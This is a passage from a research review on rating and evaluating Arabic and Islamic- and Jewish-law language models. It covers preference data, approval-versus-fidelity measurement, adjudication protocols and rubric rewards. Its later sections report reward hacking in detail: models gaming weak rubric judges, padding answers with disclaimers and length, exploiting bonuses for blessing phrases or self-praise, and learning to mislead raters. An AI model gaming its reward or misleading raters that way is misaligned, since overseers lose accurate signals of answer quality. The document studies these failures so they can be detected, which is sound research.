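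The results also don't show whether training encouraged guessing, because the paper reports wrong and unattempted answers separately only for models without the extra training. A model that guesses more often can raise both its share of correct answers and its share of false ones. ALLaM could have gained little this way, since it originally left only about 4 per cent of questions unanswered. Qwen left 39 per cent unanswered in Arabic and 27 per cent in English, so some of its later gains could have come from attempting more questions.

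### Who rated the answers of Arabic models

Commercial and national developers have trained Arabic models on far more comparisons. They typically use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model. Three technical reports, *ALLaM* (2024), *Fanar* (2025) and *Fanar 2.0* (2026), state who chose the preferred answers.

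| Model | Pairs | Who chose the preferred answers | What they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 25,854, expanded to about 245,000 | Early testers and human reviewers | Quality and alignment of the preferred answer |
| Fanar | About 250,000 | Mostly LLM judges, with users for sensitive cultural topics | Overall quality, as a score or a vote |
| Fanar 2.0 | 280,000 | LLM judges for synthetic pairs, plus answers that users had disliked | Quality, clarity, values and cultural fit |

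None of the three reports describes a check against a school's books. A fourth, *Jais 2* (2026), describes more than 200,000 pairs in categories such as general conversation, Arabic and mathematics.

Fanar's developers came closest to training on jurists' preferences. They report adding "expert-driven" examples and preference pairs on nuanced topics, including controversial Islamic issues, to their training data. They don't identify the experts or their schools of Islamic law, or give separate results for these pairs.

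The same report offers evidence that its main LLM judge could stand in for human raters. Users agreed with the judge's choices about 87 per cent of the time on some 700 prompts. But the developers had selected prompts for which a user had disliked the model's original answer and the judge had scored it below 7 out of 10. The users then compared that answer with the best of several new ones. High agreement was likely because a user and the judge had both already rated one of the two answers poorly. The users also came from many professions, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a jurist would have voted.

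After Fanar's final round of training, users disliked noticeably fewer answers, but scores on automatic tests fell slightly. The tests covered general abilities, and language models marked some of them, so this is only weak evidence that approval and correctness diverged.

ALLaM's reviewers checked the preferred answers but did not verify that the rejected ones were worse. Shapira and colleagues pointed out that if both answers gave the right ruling, the model could learn only about style or completeness from the pair. One purpose of the training was to make the model less terse. Religion was among the topics of the training prompts, but the human evaluation covered seven other subjects, including history, health and ethics, so it could not have detected a change in the model's religious answers.

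Fanar 2.0's developers also trained the model to abstain when it didn't know an answer. They found questions that an earlier version had answered with invented information and replaced those answers with "I don't know" or a similar reply. On the Arabic half of IslamicFaithQA, Bhatia and colleagues found that the resulting model, Fanar-2-27B, got 21.5 per cent of questions wrong and did not attempt 30.3 per cent. The older Fanar-1-9B got 54.1 per cent wrong and did not attempt 11.4 per cent. The newer model is also three times as large, so the difference can't be attributed to the abstention training alone.

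### Assistants with good ratings

Two religious assistants have collected human ratings, but their developers don't report training on them. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each question to a suitable tool. One tool calculates inheritance shares and gives separate results where the Hanafi school differs from the majority. The system answered 65.4 per cent of IslamicFaithQA correctly, compared with 48.2 per cent for Fanar-2-27B alone. Users liked 77.4 per cent of the 6,441 answers they rated, but the paper doesn't report how many of those answers were right.

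The other assistant is Ansari. Its developers, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), report in *Ansari* that people rated 34 of its answers during Ramadan, gave them an average of 4.41 out of 5 and found no hallucinations. When the IslamicLegalBench team tested Ansari on the benchmark's 718 questions, the hallucination rate was 21.4 per cent. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 34 answers would be about 0.03 per cent, so luck doesn't explain the difference.

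The Ramadan questions were probably easier, and IslamicLegalBench counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. The raters may also have missed errors. Having the benchmark's experts mark the same 34 answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Inheritance, rabbinic Hebrew and Icelandic courts

Inheritance law looks well suited to training without human raters, because a program can check each heir's share. According to *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (2025), the 2025 QIAS contest supplied 9,446 multiple-choice questions with answers for training. The questions came from a collection of IslamWeb fatwas, and an expert in inheritance law validated the questions. An entry in the next year's contest, *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026), combined 100,000 artificial cases with retrieval and a program that checked the output.

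No published QIAS entry seems to have been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, though the contests drew many teams and one may have tried it. Rewarding the right option would also reinforce any faulty reasoning that led to it, and random guessing would earn the reward one time in six. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* examined the justifications for 40 correct answers and found that the weaker models often reached the right option through the same kinds of error that appeared in their wrong answers. In one case, Fanar assumed that the deceased had children, although the question mentioned none.

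For Jewish law, there seems to be no published model trained on human ratings of rabbinic answers. *Introducing BEREL* (2022) describes a model trained on about 220 million words from two libraries of rabbinic texts. The model represents the meaning of words in context but does not write answers. *Introducing DictaLM* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2023) presents a text-generating model for rabbinic and historical Hebrew, released as a starting point for further training. A developer would have to train it to answer questions before rabbis could rate its answers.

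*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) made the missing comparison on a small scale in secular law, testing models with and without preference training on summaries of court rulings. A legal expert scored the quality of the Icelandic separately from legal accuracy. Two versions of Llama 2 had similar scores for language, but the one trained on preference pairs was more accurate on the law. This is the opposite of the feared result, but the test covered only 25 rulings, and the models had the source text in front of them. All the models scored well below human-written summaries, particularly on legal accuracy.

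## How can the gap between ratings and fidelity be measured?

None of the projects that trained Arabic models published both scholars' ratings and adjudicated fidelity for the same answers. A developer needs both, from before and after training, to tell whether higher ratings mean more faithful answers. The closest precedent for such a test is the experiment by Wen and colleagues. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* found serious faults in how the team trained its models, but a developer can still copy the team's evaluation method.

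### Writing the answer key first

The developer starts by choosing one school and listing the books that settle its rulings, ranked in case they conflict. For the Shafi'i school, a developer following al-Akiti's advice would rank the latest manuals above the *Minhaj*. For Ashkenazi practice, Isserles's gloss takes precedence over Karo's text. Without such a list, two adjudicators could each quote a respected book and reach opposite verdicts.

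The developer then needs a set of questions, perhaps 400, that it did not use in training. As in the test for stringency drift, about half should concern acts that the school permits and half acts that it forbids. The developer should also count how often each version gives each ruling. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training on the reading task, their models chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. Accuracy alone, which was close to chance, would not have revealed this.

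Two adjudicators then write the answer key with the books open, before they see any model's answer. Each separately records the ruling, its conditions and the page that states them. Whenever they differ, a third adjudicator must read the pages and settle the matter with them. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined a six-language test set in which a third person reviewed only some of the disagreements. In 98.7 per cent of the rest, the published label was the first annotator's view, and users of the test set had no way of knowing. The rate of third review also differed by language, at 25 per cent of the Polish prompts and 61 per cent of the Hindi ones. A developer who tests in both Arabic and English should follow the same review rule in both.

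Adjudicators sometimes disagree because the school of law is itself divided. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Forum AI handles reasonable disagreement among experts. It passes the question to a larger group and, if that group can't agree, takes a majority vote. In religious law, a vote could erase a disagreement that the school recognises. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines an alternative, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable instead of choosing one.

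The key can likewise list more than one acceptable answer. For a Sephardi who asks about rice at Passover, the list would include "yes" and "yes, though some communities avoid it", but not "no Sephardi may eat it". An opinion doesn't qualify just because it appears in a book of the school. Ahmad ibn Hanbal's reported objection to the absent funeral prayer would be excluded because the Hanbali school settled on the other view.

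Some questions will have no firm answer. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test that experts wrote for AI models. They accepted 668 questions as released, corrected 1,143 and labelled the other 689 uncertain. For each uncertain question, they noted the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. An answer key for Maliki law needs the same label for questions about contracts that no manual covers. The developer would leave those questions out of the fidelity score and report how many there were.

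### Rating and adjudicating the same answers

Both versions of the model answer all 400 questions, and the developer mixes the 800 answers in one queue for ordinary raters. These raters get the same instructions and time as the raters whose scores trained the model. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters don't know which version wrote an answer, and nobody sees the same question twice.

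Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25, and counted anything above 50 as approval. A developer who uses a ten-point scale has to choose a threshold, such as 7, before looking at the results. The confidence levels themselves are also worth recording. After the model was trained, raters on the reading task accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence, while raters on the programming task mostly accepted wrong answers with 75 per cent confidence.

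A separate panel compares every answer with the key. Its members see neither the ratings nor the model version, but they could guess the version if training has made answers longer or added references. To prevent this, an assistant can first reduce each answer to its ruling and conditions in plain words. Someone should check a sample of these summaries against the originals.

The panel has to look at every answer, including those that all the raters approved. Evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had reviewers check chatbot answers to medical questions section by section. GPT-5, used as an extra checker, then flagged 389 sections that no reviewer had marked. Adjudicators confirmed errors in most of the disputed sections they examined. An individual reviewer had found only 21 per cent of the errors, judged by the medical adjudicators' verdicts.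 That figure is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because they were told not to verify references, while adjudicators could count citation errors and missing information.

Cecil and Freedman also found that most of the longer answers that reviewers rated fully accurate had an error in at least one section. A panel that formed only an overall impression could likewise miss a single wrong condition in a religious-law answer.

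In that study, adjudicators saw earlier reviewers' comments after giving their own first judgement. The reviewers sometimes pointed out real errors, but a persuasive but wrong comment could have changed a correct verdict. A panel on religious law should record its verdict before reading anyone else's notes.

Preparing the answer key takes most of the time. Suppose two adjudicators each need twenty minutes to settle a question by consulting the books and three minutes to compare an answer with the key. Together they would spend about 267 hours settling the 400 questions and 80 hours comparing the 800 answers. After another round of training, they could reuse the key and check the 400 new answers in 40 hours.

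### The gap and the false approval rate

Approval is the share of answers that the raters accept, and fidelity is the share that the panel finds correct. The gap is approval minus fidelity. The developer calculates how much the gap grew during training by subtracting the change in fidelity from the change in approval. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept.

The figures in this table are invented. Each version of the model gave 400 answers.

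| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 180 | 205 |
| Right answers rejected | 40 | 23 |
| Wrong answers approved | 60 | 107 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 120 | 65 |
| Approval | 60% | 78% |
| Fidelity | 55% | 57% |
| Gap | 5 points | 21 points |
| False approval rate | 33% | 62% |

Approval rose by 18 points and fidelity by 2, so the gap grew by 16.

Each proportion has a sampling error of about 5 points. For the first approval figure, for example, the usual 95 per cent margin is

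1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400) ≈ 4.8 points.

The 2-point rise in fidelity could therefore easily be due to chance. The gap grew by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain that growth.

Only part of that growth is harmful. Raters approved 60 wrong answers before training and 107 afterwards, which accounts for 11.75 points. The other 4.25 points came from right answers, of which raters rejected 40 before training and 23 afterwards, perhaps because the trained model explained its correct rulings better. The gap combines these two changes, so the developer also needs the false approval rate.

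The false approval rate can also be misleading. If training corrected the model's crude mistakes and left only subtle ones, raters would accept a larger share of the remaining wrong answers, even if none of them had become more convincing. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. They also checked that the overall result was not due to a few gullible raters. The error rate rose for 71 and 76 per cent of raters in the two reading setups and for 90 per cent in programming.

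### When the errors cancel out

A gap of zero doesn't mean that the raters are accurate. If F is fidelity, a is the false approval rate and r is the share of right answers that raters reject, then

gap = a(1 − F) − rF.

False approvals raise the average rating and false rejections lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a case in which the false approval rate (a) is 30 per cent and the false rejection rate (r) is 10 per cent. The two kinds of error cancel out when fidelity is 75 per cent. Out of 400 answers, raters would then approve 30 of the 100 wrong ones and reject 30 of the 300 right ones, so approval would also be 75 per cent.

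Now suppose training doubles both errors, so that raters approve 60 wrong answers and reject 60 right ones. Approval, fidelity and the gap are unchanged, but twice as many wrong rulings have a scholar's approval. Raters who insist on citations could produce this pattern by rejecting correct answers that cite nothing and accepting wrong ones that cite several books.

If a developer knows both error rates, a standard correction recovers fidelity from approval, written here as A:

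F = (A − a) / (1 − a − r).

With the invented figures from before training, the formula gives the correct fidelity, (0.60 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333 − 0.182), or 55 per cent. If the developer then skipped the second adjudication and applied the old error rates to the new approval figure of 78 per cent, the formula would give a fidelity of 92 per cent, when the true figure is 57 per cent.

The formula fails here because it assumes that raters are as good at spotting wrong answers as they were before. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and it is reasonable when only the proportion of right answers changes. But training on ratings can also change what the wrong answers look like. A developer who can't adjudicate every answer should therefore adjudicate a random sample from each version of the model and recalculate the raters' error rates after every round of training.

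### Editing an answer without changing its ruling

The gap doesn't show which features of the answers raised their ratings. The developer can find out with paired edits, like those proposed for testing classical style, by changing one feature at a time in the model's own answers and having new raters score the results.

| Edit | What stays the same | Expected effect if raters judge only the law |
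|---|---|---|
| Remove the citations | Ruling, conditions and reasons | None |
| Put classical wording into modern language | Ruling, conditions and citations | None |
| Soften the tone, for example from "This is forbidden" to "I'm afraid this is forbidden" | Ruling, conditions and citations | None |
| Reverse the ruling or drop a condition | Style and citations | Lower rating |

The last edit is a control. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a good evaluator must do more than ignore superficial changes, since one who gave every answer the same score would do that perfectly. They tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. With thresholds set so that at least nine in ten harmless edits left the verdict unchanged, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of those edits but changed it after only 31.9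 per cent of the edits that changed the correct verdict. They were also better at detecting that a claim covered more cases than that it was worded more strongly. If jurists or reward models have the same weakness, they may detect when an answer extends the Passover ban from eating lentils to storing them, but miss a change from "disliked" to "forbidden".

Editors can make the same mistake. Softening "forbidden" to "better avoided" changes the law as well as the tone. People sometimes disagree about whether an edit has changed the substance. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators checked edits that were meant to damage a paper's reasoning and disagreed about 40 per cent of the edits to conclusions. Some of these edits only inserted a word such as "significant". The adjudicators should therefore compare every edited answer with the key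 before anyone rates it.

Citations are the easiest feature to isolate. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes adding citation markers to answers without changing the prose, and a developer could remove them in the same way. Removing a reference is harder when it is part of the sentence, because cutting "al-Nawawi called the hadith sound" removes a claim along with the name. A reference that supports its claim also helps readers check it, so raters may be right to mark an answer down slightly when it is removed. The developer should report results separately for citations that support their claims and those that don't.

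The edits are most informative when the developer makes them to answers from both versions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that removing citations lowers approval from 60 to 56 per cent before training and from 78 to 64 per cent afterwards. The effect of citations has grown from 4 points to 14, so 10 of the 18 points by which approval rose depend on them. With 400 ratings in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that estimate is about 9 points, so a cautious developer would collect more ratings.

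A language model could do the rewriting cheaply, but it tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typing errors. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to cancel out many of these changes when testing reward models. The method is to rewrite the text a second time to restore the original feature, then compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. A classical answer would become modern and then classical again. Both rewrites would have correct spelling, so spelling could no longer affect the comparison.

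The method assumes that the model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, which might not hold in law. A model that turns modern prose into classical prose might choose a wrong legal term because it sounds more learned, and never make the opposite mistake when turning classical prose into modern prose. Rewriting twice would not cancel out that error, but an adjudicator would catch it.

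### How much do adjudicators agree?

If adjudicators often disagree, fidelity is a shaky standard. Simple percentages exaggerate their agreement, because two people who guessed would sometimes give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two adjudicators each pass 60 of 100 answers and agree on 80. By chance alone they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but counts disagreements:

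α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It works for any number of raters, even if some skip answers, and it can treat scores of 1 and 3 as further apart than scores of 2 and 3. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Atif and colleagues had two annotators in each language check a sample of model answers on FiqhQA, the test of four schools' rulings, with 48 answers per language. Agreement between the annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.82 in English and 0.69 in Arabic. By the convention they cite, 0.8 or more is highly reliable, and values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. The Arabic figure is barely above the lower threshold, and with so few answers it could easily have fallen below it.

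Bhatia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51 for human annotators on 200 answers from IslamicFaithQA. If chance agreement was about half, the annotators agreed on roughly three quarters of the answers. This is weak agreement for a test whose questions are supposed to have one clear answer. But IslamicFaithQA and FiqhQA used different statistics and marking schemes, so the figures don't prove that FiqhQA is easier to mark.

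Both studies measured agreement on whether an answer matched a reference answer, not on whether the reference answer stated the law correctly. If a reference answer confuses "prescribed" with "permitted", as FiqhQA's may do for the Hanbali view of the absent funeral prayer, two annotators could agree perfectly and both grade by the same mistake. A developer should therefore report agreement on writing the reference answers separately from agreement on comparing other answers with them.

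A low alpha doesn't always mean that the experts are unreliable. In the study by Cecil and Freedman, two medical adjudicators judged the same 114 sections and agreed on 92 of them, or 81 per cent, but alpha was only 0.05. They agreed that 90 sections contained an error and that 2 did not. Because so many of the verdicts were "error", chance alone would produce agreement on about 80 per cent. Errors were so common because the researchers had sent the adjudicators mainly disputed passages. A developer should measure agreement on a random sample of answers and publish the counts along with alpha.

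### What errors in the standard would do

Random mistakes by the panel matter less than might be expected. Suppose the panel in the invented example reverses 10 per cent of its verdicts, regardless of what the raters thought. The false approval rate would appear to rise from 39 to 66 per cent, instead of the true 33 to 62. The gap between ratings and fidelity would still grow by about 16 points.

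Mistakes in the answer key are more serious, and even experts make them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. When Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on their corrected version of the exam, accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher on average.

A faulty key usually makes the model look worse than it is, which enlarges the gap. If a tenth of the questions have two acceptable rulings but the key lists only one, and the model gives the unlisted one half the time, measured fidelity would be 5 points too low. That is enough to account for the whole gap before training in the invented example. A faulty key would be a poor explanation for the gap's later growth, because both versions are graded against the same key. It could explain the growth if the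 model had learned during training to prefer rulings missing from the key. The adjudicators could look for this by rereading the books on questions where the two versions disagree.

### Do adjudicators share the raters' biases?

The adjudicators may have studied at the same seminaries as the raters and may admire the same style of prose. If a wrong answer with elegant Arabic and six references impresses a rater, it might impress an adjudicator too.

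The protocol limits this influence. The adjudicators decide what the law is before they read any answer, so a model's style can't affect the answer key. They then compare a plain summary of each ruling with the key and must cite the page that confirms or contradicts the ruling. The summaries leave out much of what might impress them in the full answers, but they could still read an ambiguous one generously.

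Any remaining bias would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that, after training, the panel in the invented example passed 20 of the 172 wrong answers because they were well written. Measured fidelity would be 62 per cent instead of 57, and the measured gap would be 16 points instead of 21. A developer who found a large gap could therefore still trust that it was real, but finding no gap would be weaker evidence that none existed.

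An adjudicator might also have the opposite bias and fail correct answers out of dislike for polished machine prose, which would make a gap appear where none exists. The developer can test for both biases by mixing some of the edited pairs, unsummarised, into the panel's queue. If adjudicators pass the classical version of a ruling more often than the modern one, the difference measures their preference for that style.

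A second panel with a different background offers another check. Cecil and Freedman used medical experts, who could draw on clinical experience, and professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence. The two groups agreed on 73 per cent of their judgements. For Maliki law, the second panel could be historians who read legal Arabic well but never trained as muftis. Their disagreements with the jurists would show the developer which verdicts follow from the text alone and which depend on knowing how the school interprets it.

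Both panels could still share a reading that the original author would have rejected. That would rarely count as an error here, because the model has to report what the school teaches today, which depends on how later jurists read the passage.

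## Do separate scoring criteria prevent the gaming?

Paired edits can show a developer that raters reward citations or classical style, but they don't stop a model from exploiting that preference. A common remedy is a rubric, a list of criteria that a rater or an LLM judge marks separately. A rubric can give points for the ruling and none for the prose. Nobody seems to have trained a model on religious law this way, but experiments in medicine and science show that models game rubrics too, and that how the developer combines the marks matters a great deal.

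### A rubric for one question

Suppose a user writes: "I follow the Hanbali school. May I pray the funeral prayer for my uncle, who died abroad?" The school permits this, as al-Mardawi recorded, although Ahmad ibn Hanbal reportedly objected and Ibn Taymiyya allowed it only if nobody had yet prayed over the dead person.

| Criterion | The answer passes if it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | says that the Hanbali school allows the prayer | Required for any credit |
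| Strictness | adds no restriction that the school doesn't impose, such as Ibn Taymiyya's | Required for any credit |
| Status | presents this as the opinion the school relies on, not as one Hanbali view among several | 2 points |
| Citations | gives at least one reference, and every reference exists and supports its claim | 2 points |
| Scope | leaves out other schools, or mentions them briefly and correctly | 1 point |
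| Style | (not scored) | None |

An answer that meets both requirements gets 5 points and can earn up to 5 more. "Yes, the Hanbali school allows this" scores 8 out of 10, and adding a correct reference to al-Mardawi would raise it to 10. A learned essay that concludes in favour of Ibn Taymiyya's restriction scores 0. If the question concerned an act that the school forbids, an answer that invented an exception would fail the strictness criterion.

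"I don't know" again needs its own score. If it earns 3 points, a typical right answer earns 8 and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing raises the model's expected score only when the model is more than 37.5 per cent confident in its answer.

### Weights and conditions

Many rubrics simply add up the points. Suppose a developer gives the ruling a weight of 3, citations 2, breadth 2 and style 1.

| Answer | Points added up | Ruling required for any credit |
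|---|---|---|
| Right ruling, nothing else | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Wrong ruling, with citations, breadth and style | 5/8 | 0 |
| Right ruling, with citations, breadth and style | 8/8 | 8/8 |

The scholarly-sounding wrong answer scores higher than the plain correct one, even though its citations can be accurate. For example, it could correctly cite the report about Ahmad ibn Hanbal but wrongly conclude that the school forbids the prayer.

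Raising the weight of the ruling to 6 would put the plain right answer ahead, by 6/11 to 5/11. But if all the model's answers to a question are wrong, training on the total points still makes the most ornate one more likely. If an answer must have the right ruling to earn any points, the wrong answers all score 0 and training changes nothing. But the model then learns nothing from a hard question until it happens to give the right ruling.

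Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used such a condition to train a model on questions about images, labelling each criterion essential or additional. An answer gets 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise gets the weighted sum. Across fifteen tests, their method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than training that used only automatic checks of the answer. The method included several other changes, so the condition may account for only part of the gain.

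One of those changes would suit religious law. When a program can check a criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct one, and the program compares it with the correct one. A developer could have a model label each answer "allowed", "not allowed" or "no ruling given", and have a program compare that label with the answer key. A model that hasn't seen the key is less likely to read the right ruling into an answer that never states it.

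### Points the model didn't earn

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model in training gets credit it doesn't deserve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A single LLM judge supplied the training score, either the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the run.

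Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference judges. They marked the same answers using the same rubrics, but their marks were not used in training. In a test before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92 per cent in both subjects.

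Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the exploitation rate, the share of newly awarded credit that the reference judges reject:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over all criteria for all test questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three reference judges reject the credit, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training judge newly credits an answer for its ruling (weight 3), citations (2) and breadth (2), and all three reference judges reject only the credit for citations. The rate for that answer is 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

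| Subject | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Using a larger model didn't help. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 per cent in medicine under the weak judge and rose by about 25 points.

The rate counts only new credits, so it can also rise because genuine gains run out. The scores are clearer evidence of gaming. Under the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the reference judges' score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

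A language model sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the judge's mistake. The examples from religious law in this table are invented.

| Judge's mistake | Share | What it could look like in religious law |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires the Shafi'i permission and the condition about the town, but the answer gives only the permission |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer praises the hadith about the Negus but never gives the school's ruling |
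| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion requires "disliked", but the answer says "forbidden" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A developer can prevent many mistakes of the first type by putting each condition in its own criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a test that can catch the second type by removing the required evidence from an answer and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

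Running three reference judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score, so it could signal when to stop training. The training score under the weak judge gave no such signal. But the measure follows performance on the rubric, so it can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

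### Better judging, worse answers

A separate problem was that the rubrics rewarded the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. When given the rubrics, the three reference judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent.

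The judges also gave marks from 1 to 7 without a rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these marks told the judges to score a response with many items and several errors lower than a short, accurate one, which may have widened the gap. But the trained model's answers had also nearly tripled in length, and they contained more false claims.

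Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics rewarded. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 per cent went to avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

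HealthBench gives 22.5 per cent of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. On its questions, judges picked the same winner with and without the rubric 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent on the original prompts. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

A rubric for religious law could easily have the same imbalance, because signs of learning are easier to list than possible errors.

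| Criterion | How a model can pass without the ruling | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| "Cites classical works" | Add famous titles | Every reference must support its claim, and extra ones earn nothing |
| "Acknowledges scholarly disagreement" | List every school's view | Only the entry for the named school counts |
| "Advises the user to consult a scholar" | End every answer with that advice | No credit when the school's books settle the question |

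A rubric made up only of prohibitions would fail in the opposite way. The answer "Scholars differ, so ask one you trust" contains no false reference, invented restriction or mistake about another school, so it would pass every criterion unless the rubric also required the answer to state the ruling.

### Is the problem in the criteria or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the main cause is adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easier points elsewhere, rather than missing penalties. The experiments used Qwen3-4B and medical rubrics. "Coverage" is the model's score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble those used in training. "Appropriateness" is its score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. An LLM judge scored both.

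| How the training score was calculated | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Points added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group passes | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
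| Groups rewritten, with conditions that cancel a group's credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training a model on the sum of its points across separate criteria more than halved the appropriateness of its answers. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Changing the criteria's weights did not improve appropriateness. Requiring answers to meet every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss, with the criteria's wording unchanged.

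The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the original model's answers. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. A developer could run the same test on a religious-law rubric by deleting the sentence that contains the ruling. If the score hardly falls, the rubric isn't ready for training.

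These results favour making the ruling a condition over giving it a larger weight, but every trained model in the table was still much less appropriate than the untrained one. The paper attributes this to the fact that models could still add up points across groups, so extra material still raised their scores. In science, either grouping the original criteria or rewriting them one by one recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while doing both recovered 7.5. The wording of the criteria therefore matters too, and the explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues may be partly right.

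### When the judge has a taste for blessings

Leaving style out of the rubric doesn't stop a judge from rewarding it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by giving the reward a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one LLM judge scores the answer by the rubric, and another looks for a single irrelevant feature. The training score is

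rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Because the rubric score is also available separately, the researchers can see when the model starts to pursue the bonus instead.

Researchers tested four features on two subjects, health and following instructions. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and subject.

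| Subject | Feature | Odds ratio | Training step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers early in training. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each subject, the model exploited a feature sooner when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers, presumably because training for quality also made the feature more frequent.

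Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for blessings raised it only to 43.2, and training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

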